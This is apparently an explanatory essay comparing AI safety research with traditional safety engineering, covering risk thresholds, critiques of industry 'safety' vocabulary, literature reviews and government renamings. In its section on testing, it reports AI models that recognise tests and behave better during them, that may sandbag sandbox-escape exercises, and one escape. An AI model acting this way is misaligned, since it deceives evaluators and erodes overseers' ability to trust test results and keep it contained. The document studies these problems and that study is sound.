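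Safety engineers usually combine the probability of an accident with its severity, which is difficult for extreme risks. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of human extinction can look infinite, so that even a tiny probability of it would rule out every model. They suggest the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. This doesn't solve the problem, because no cost is too high to avoid an infinite loss, so somebody still has to decide how much risk of extinction is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby treat tolerability as a social and political question, and note that Britain settled its approach to nuclear risk after a public inquiry.

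The newest difficulty is that some models can tell when they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers will then see it misbehave in

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

of their tests, or 1 in 1,000, which is a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests would only give them a more precise wrong answer. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that a new training method had cut a model's covert misbehaviour from more than 10% of tests to less than 1%. They also found that models misbehaved less when they realised somebody was testing them, so the real improvement may be smaller.

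A similar problem arose in car testing when Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and European regulators now require road tests. AI developers can similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests and in real use. This works for common faults, but not for one so rare and serious that its first appearance would be a disaster. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should also track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which they will block a run.

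Bloomfield and Rushby would rely less on such tests in any case, because they think testing a black box gives very little confidence. But the safeguards around the model need testing too. When OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of a sandbox, a model that recognises the exercise could hold back and make the sandbox look stronger than it is. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by checking the sandbox without the model, inspecting the network's settings and proving parts of the isolation software correct. The September escape began with a mistake in those settings, which is the kind of fault an inspection can find.

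## Who may use the name, and what publication counts show

When AI companies started writing about safety cases, some safety engineers thought they were using the field's terms without doing the work those terms require. Heidy Khlaaf has made this complaint most forcefully. *Computer Says Kill*, a Computer Says Maybe podcast that interviewed her, describes her as an expert on safety-critical systems such as power grids, nuclear plants and weapons. According to the podcast, she thinks the AI industry is redefining and shrinking an established field. She doesn't object to using the older methods on AI, and in 2022 she and researchers at OpenAI published a hazard analysis of models that write code.

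### Khlaaf's argument

Khlaaf is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group that often criticises the AI industry. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism". Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. In engineering, "safety" has a settled meaning. A safe system doesn't expose people or their surroundings to more risk than society will tolerate.
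2. In a democracy, elected representatives and regulators decide how much risk is tolerable. Engineers then work out whether a system stays within that limit.
3. AI developers use "safety", "safety case" and "red teaming" to mean other things, and they set their own limits.
4. Officials who buy AI for armed forces or power plants may take the familiar words as a sign that it meets the familiar standards.
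5. They may therefore approve systems that those standards would rule out.

The second step comes from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on how to judge the risks of nuclear power. Starr compared one person disabled for a year with 365 people each disabled for a day. An engineer can calculate that both cases total 365 days of disability, but has no special authority to say whether the first is worse.

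Once society has set a limit, engineers can work out what it requires of each safeguard. Suppose a chemical reactor overheats once every ten years on average, and would kill somebody each time if nothing stopped it. If the regulator tolerates one such death in 20,000 years, the chance that the emergency cooling fails when it is needed can be at most

0.00005 / 0.1 = 0.0005,

or 1 in 2,000. On the scale in IEC 61508, that calls for integrity level 3.

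Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody can do this calculation for the AI companies' safety frameworks. For example, they quote a claim that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", which doesn't define a catastrophe or give a figure for how unlikely one must be. They also object that Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to help set a target. An engineer would take the target from society's limit and use the safety case to argue that the system meets it. A company that also sets the target can choose one that its product already meets.

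The meaning of "red teaming" has changed too. In computer security, a red team stages an attack on an organisation to see whether its staff notice and respond. AI developers usually use the term for asking a model for harmful answers and then training it to refuse. Khlaaf and Myers West think this is closer to what engineers call stress testing.

The vocabulary matters because of the fourth step. An officer who has read a safety case for a helicopter could reasonably expect a document with the same name to involve similar work. It is harder to show that this expectation has already led to a bad decision. Khlaaf and Myers West's main example is Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense set up to work out how to assess generative AI. They write that the task force tested what models could do instead of starting from established safety practice, and that it ended with the creation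 of a unit for rapid experiments.

The first step is weaker than it looks, because even engineers who agree on what safety means disagree about how to assess it. Khlaaf and Myers West want limits that engineers can express as probabilities, but Leveson distrusts such probabilities for software. Engineers also have a much better claim to the word "safety" than to the phrase "AI safety". They had used the word for decades before AI companies existed, whereas Yampolskiy popularised the phrase while writing about superhuman machines.

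Khlaaf and Myers West also treat AI companies and people who fear extinction as more or less one group, and say this group uses the fear of China to speed up military AI. Some companies do sell to armed forces. But their account is hard to reconcile with a 2023 letter in which more than 30,000 people, including many who feared extinction, asked developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months.

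### Is alignment a new problem?

Some alignment researchers would reply that they took nothing from safety engineers, because they study a problem that engineers had never faced. An AI agent may look for ways around its safeguards, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree that the harms of autonomous agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

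The main objection is that much alignment research concerns an older problem. OpenAI's boat-racing program and Kletz's chemical reactor both followed bad instructions correctly. The boat drove in circles because of the score its developers had specified. Khlaaf and Myers West, arguing from the other side, miss this overlap when they write that alignment measures are not concerned with hazards arising from a system's specified intent.

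The new part seems to be a component that can predict what its overseers will do and may try to mislead them. There is a partial precedent in banks, which guard against dishonest employees by requiring two people to open a vault. It is only partial because a bank knows roughly what a dishonest employee wants and can threaten to prosecute.

A new hazard doesn't always need a new field. Safety engineers adapted their methods to nuclear reactors, which brought hazards that no engineer had dealt with before. Khlaaf and Myers West regard such adaptation as normal. To justify a separate field, alignment researchers also need to show that alignment requires different methods. That is easy to argue for MIRI's research on Löb's theorem, but much harder for putting independent checks around an agent, which Rushby recommended in 1988.

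### Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review

Published research is another guide to what AI safety consists of. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that the focus on extinction could put off researchers who don't share that worry and give the public too narrow a picture of the field. To show how much else the field covers, they carried out a systematic review, searching for papers and selecting them by rules fixed in advance.

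1. They searched two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, finishing on 1 November 2023. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to include a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". This produced 2,666 papers.
2. They traced citations from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and found 117 more.
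3. They read the titles and abstracts, and then the full texts of the papers that remained. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give safety as a clear motive, or were useful only in one narrow application. This left 383 papers, about 14% of the total.
4. They labelled each paper by the risks it addressed and the methods it used.

They sorted the risks into eight types, listed here from the most common to the least. The examples are only illustrations.

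| Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Some of the photographs used for training have the wrong labels |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell why a network rejected a loan |
| System misspecification | Developers misunderstand what a hospital needs |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from what people prefer |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot breaks things while it learns |
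| Adversarial attacks | Somebody puts stickers on a stop sign so that a car misreads it |
| Non-stationary distributions | A car trained in summer has to drive on snow |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent tampers with its own reward |

The number of papers has grown since 2016. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, reports that only a very small fraction of them deal explicitly with extinction, and that about two-thirds propose or test ways to reduce a risk. She concludes that lawmakers can act on failures they can observe without first agreeing about superintelligence. For example, they could set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, like the one in aviation.

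This is good evidence that research on AI safety, in the broad sense, is varied and mostly practical. It is weaker evidence about the relative sizes of its parts, because the totals depend heavily on the rules for including a paper.

In statistics, "robust" commonly describes a method that a few bad measurements won't throw off. Many people who write about robust methods would not say they work on AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's requirement of a safety motive should have removed a lot of these papers, but the largest of their eight types is still noise and outliers. They compare some of this work to reliability engineering, which is probably the better name, since a program that copes well with blurred photographs isn't necessarily safer.

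The review also mostly leaves out preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and entirely leaves out forums such as LessWrong. People who worry about extinction publish a lot of their work there. Suppose there are 300 papers on everyday risks, all in journals, and 300 on extinction, only 30 of them in journals. Someone who reviewed only journals would find 330 papers and conclude that 9% of the field was about extinction, when the true share was half. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the gap, but it makes the very small fraction much less informative.

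Their rules also tend to exclude the older engineering research that they want people to remember. The search terms for AI don't include "neural network" or "expert system", so Kurd and Kelly's 2003 paper on safety criteria for neural networks would turn up only if its abstract or keywords also used a term such as "machine learning". Dropping papers about one application excludes much of safety engineering research, since safety engineers usually study a particular aircraft or pump. The chart of publications by year starts in 2015. The evidence for the decades of earlier work comes from people like Rushby and Fox, and hardly at all from this review.

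Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that the focus on extinction has "perhaps" overshadowed this work, and they are right to be cautious. The claim is about attention, so the best test would be to count newspaper articles, grants and witnesses at official hearings. Kasirzadeh mentions congressional hearings and opinion pieces, but the review includes no count of them. If anything, the growth in practical papers since 2016 suggests that fear of extinction did not keep them out of the journals.

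### How the numbers change with the definition

Other researchers have counted by different rules and found fields of very different sizes. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers published from 1985 to 2019 and included ethics, policy, privacy, fairness and explaining how AI systems reach their decisions. The journal with the most papers on technical safety was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249. They left out verification, one of the oldest parts of the subject, because their searches for it returned too many irrelevant papers.

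In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) fixed one weakness of the earlier review by adding preprints from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check the results.

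| Count | What it covers | Number of papers | When growth began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Technical safety, ethics and policy, 1985 to 2019 | More than 3,000 | 2003 for ethics, about 2015 for the whole |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Mostly peer-reviewed papers with a safety motive, to November 2023 | 383 | 2016 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | Similar papers plus laboratory preprints, to July 2025 | 1,780 | Not given |
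| Roytburg and Miller | Conference papers with at least one safety keyword, 2020 to 2025 | 3,483 | Not given |

Adding preprints and 20 more months of research made the field's publication count more than four times as large. Including ethics moved the start of the field's growth more than a decade earlier.

The dates in the last column show when a subject began to expand, which may be long after it started, so a rise from 2015 is compatible with Rushby's 1988 report. The rise may also reflect the growth of machine learning more than growing interest in safety. Suppose that 2% of machine learning papers concern safety every year. If the total rises from 10,000 papers to 50,000, the number on safety rises from 200 to 1,000, although researchers are no more interested in safety than before. Tracking the share would be better. In Roytburg and Miller's data, papers with a safety keyword make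 up about 3.4% of all papers at the 12 conferences over the whole period.

Counts of people and money also depend on definitions. Longterm Wiki gives the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, about 600 of them in technical research, and puts philanthropic funding at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, the 1,100 work at organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety, while the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours counts several thousand by including people at universities and large AI companies. Both sites are repeating other people's estimates, so the figures are rough.

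A safety engineer who assesses neural networks for a car maker would probably not be among the 1,100. Yampolskiy's estimate of 100 people in 2016 probably left out such engineers too, so the number of people in the narrow field may really have grown about tenfold in nine years. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for engineers who work on the safety of AI. The funding figure covers only philanthropy, so it leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams and what car makers and aviation regulators spend on assurance.

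### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller also studied how often AI safety researchers write papers with researchers in AI ethics, which deals with problems such as bias, fairness and accountability. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within the same camp rose to 90.7%.

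They shuffled the labels and links at random to check that the separation was not due to chance. But researchers tend to write with people in their own laboratory, so other neighbouring subjects might look just as divided. The authors' interests also overlapped more than their collaborations did. About half of those 4,564 authors had matched keywords from both lists.

In a 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each of 3,536 papers on AI safety or ethics engaged with the other field. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly hostile. The researchers describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields. But a paper that never mentions the other field also gets the lowest score, even though someone writing about bias in mortgage lending, for example, may have no reason to discuss superintelligence.

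Neither study covers safety engineering, and there seems to be no similar study of how often AI safety researchers and safety engineers cite one another or work together. Such a study would have to include the engineers' own journals and conferences, which are missing from Roytburg and Miller's sample of 12 conferences. For now, the best evidence comes from individual reference lists. Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox cited almost none of the main engineering work in 2012, while Bragg and Habli cited Bostrom in 2018. A handful of papers can show that some people read both literatures, but not how many.

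Sarah Dean and colleagues explained the distance differently in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*. They compared AI safety with research on fairness and on machines that work alongside people, such as robots and traffic systems, and concluded that the three had no common origin. The researchers who studied machines working with people had inherited methods from aerospace, including mathematical guarantees and backup equipment, but didn't call their subject AI safety. Dean and colleagues thought that such names "ought not be taken too seriously", because all three groups wanted systems that were safe and fair and could work without constant supervision. If they are right, a search for the phrase "AI safety" will miss some of the research most closely related to safety engineering.

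In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the narrow field as a community and described how it sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. On Computer Says Maybe, Ahmed talked about a community that keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency. A student might read on a forum that AI could soon cause a catastrophe, get career advice from a charity that agrees, and then win a grant from a funder who also agrees. All three sources may have got the view from the same few people, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems, just as several safeguards protect less than expected when one fault can disable them all.

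This is a good reason not to treat agreement within the community as strong evidence, but it doesn't show that the community is wrong. Safety engineers also share textbooks, employers and professional bodies, and nobody treats those ties as evidence against their methods, such as fault trees.

### Which meaning would be most useful

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which meaning of "AI safety" would be best to adopt, leaving the history aside. They want a meaning that explains what the field's central research has in common and helps to reduce harm. They argue that the broad meaning, research that aims to reduce harm from AI, does both better than a meaning limited to catastrophes or to engineering.

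They reject the catastrophic meaning because most technical research consists of experiments on existing models, and because small and large harms often have the same cause. A chatbot can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. Someone who learns to deal with one may also learn to deal with the other, so it makes little sense to put them in different fields. They also reject the engineering meaning, because it would leave out philosophy and policy research.

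To compare the effects on harm, they imagine three research communities. The first supports whichever projects will reduce harm the most. The second does the same but considers only projects on catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering projects. The first community can choose any project that the others can, so it should reduce harm at least as much.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume that the first community chooses well, but real funders find it much easier to measure the benefit of fixing a biased hiring program than of preventing a disaster that has never happened. With one shared budget, they might neglect disaster prevention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still get priority if it deserved it. That is true of their imaginary community, but real funders might need to set aside some money for this work. They could do this without giving the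 whole field a narrow name, just as a medical charity can have a separate fund for rare diseases.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's engineering meaning is also narrower than what many safety engineers do. It would exclude licensing proposals, but Leveson's control diagrams include regulators, and in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* Dobbe uses her work to argue for better governance. Even a meaning that covered governance would leave out some research on superhuman machines, so their main objection still holds.

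They therefore want AI companies to stop running separate ethics and safety teams, and researchers who study social harms to publish in the same places as those who study catastrophic ones. They also want governments to consult experts on both. Officials who think AI safety means preventing extinction may not think to consult someone who investigates car crashes.

### From "safety" to "security"

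Governments have recently become less keen on the word "safety". Britain held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and set up its AI Safety Institute the same month. France named its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and that reliable power plants would help to win it.

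Khlaaf and Myers West point out that power plants are reliable partly because of safety engineering. They argue that Vance could dismiss safety as hand-wringing because AI developers had separated the word from its older meaning. This may be partly why, but politicians who dislike regulation have complained about safety rules in many industries where the word kept its meaning.

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

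Engineers usually distinguish security, which protects against people who intend harm, from safety, which also covers accidents. If somebody hacks a self-driving car and crashes it, security has failed. The Uber crash in Arizona was a safety failure, because nobody meant to hurt Elaine Herzberg. Taken literally, Britain's new name would cover only the first kind of crash. An AI agent that breaks out of a test is harder to classify, because it can behave like an attacker even though nobody intended an attack.

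In practice the change was smaller than the new name suggests. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. It kept testing frontier models, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, so the narrow field gained money even after the institute dropped "safety" from its name. People who study bias had more reason to feel excluded, because the government had said that bias would not be a focus.

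Safety engineers may not have lost much, because the institute had mainly tested models under its old name too. Khlaaf and Myers West compare its approach to Task Force Lima's, and object that such tests examine what a model can do in general instead of whether a particular use of it is safe. The institute had also supported research on safety cases, which is closer to what they want, although they would probably dispute that these were real safety cases.
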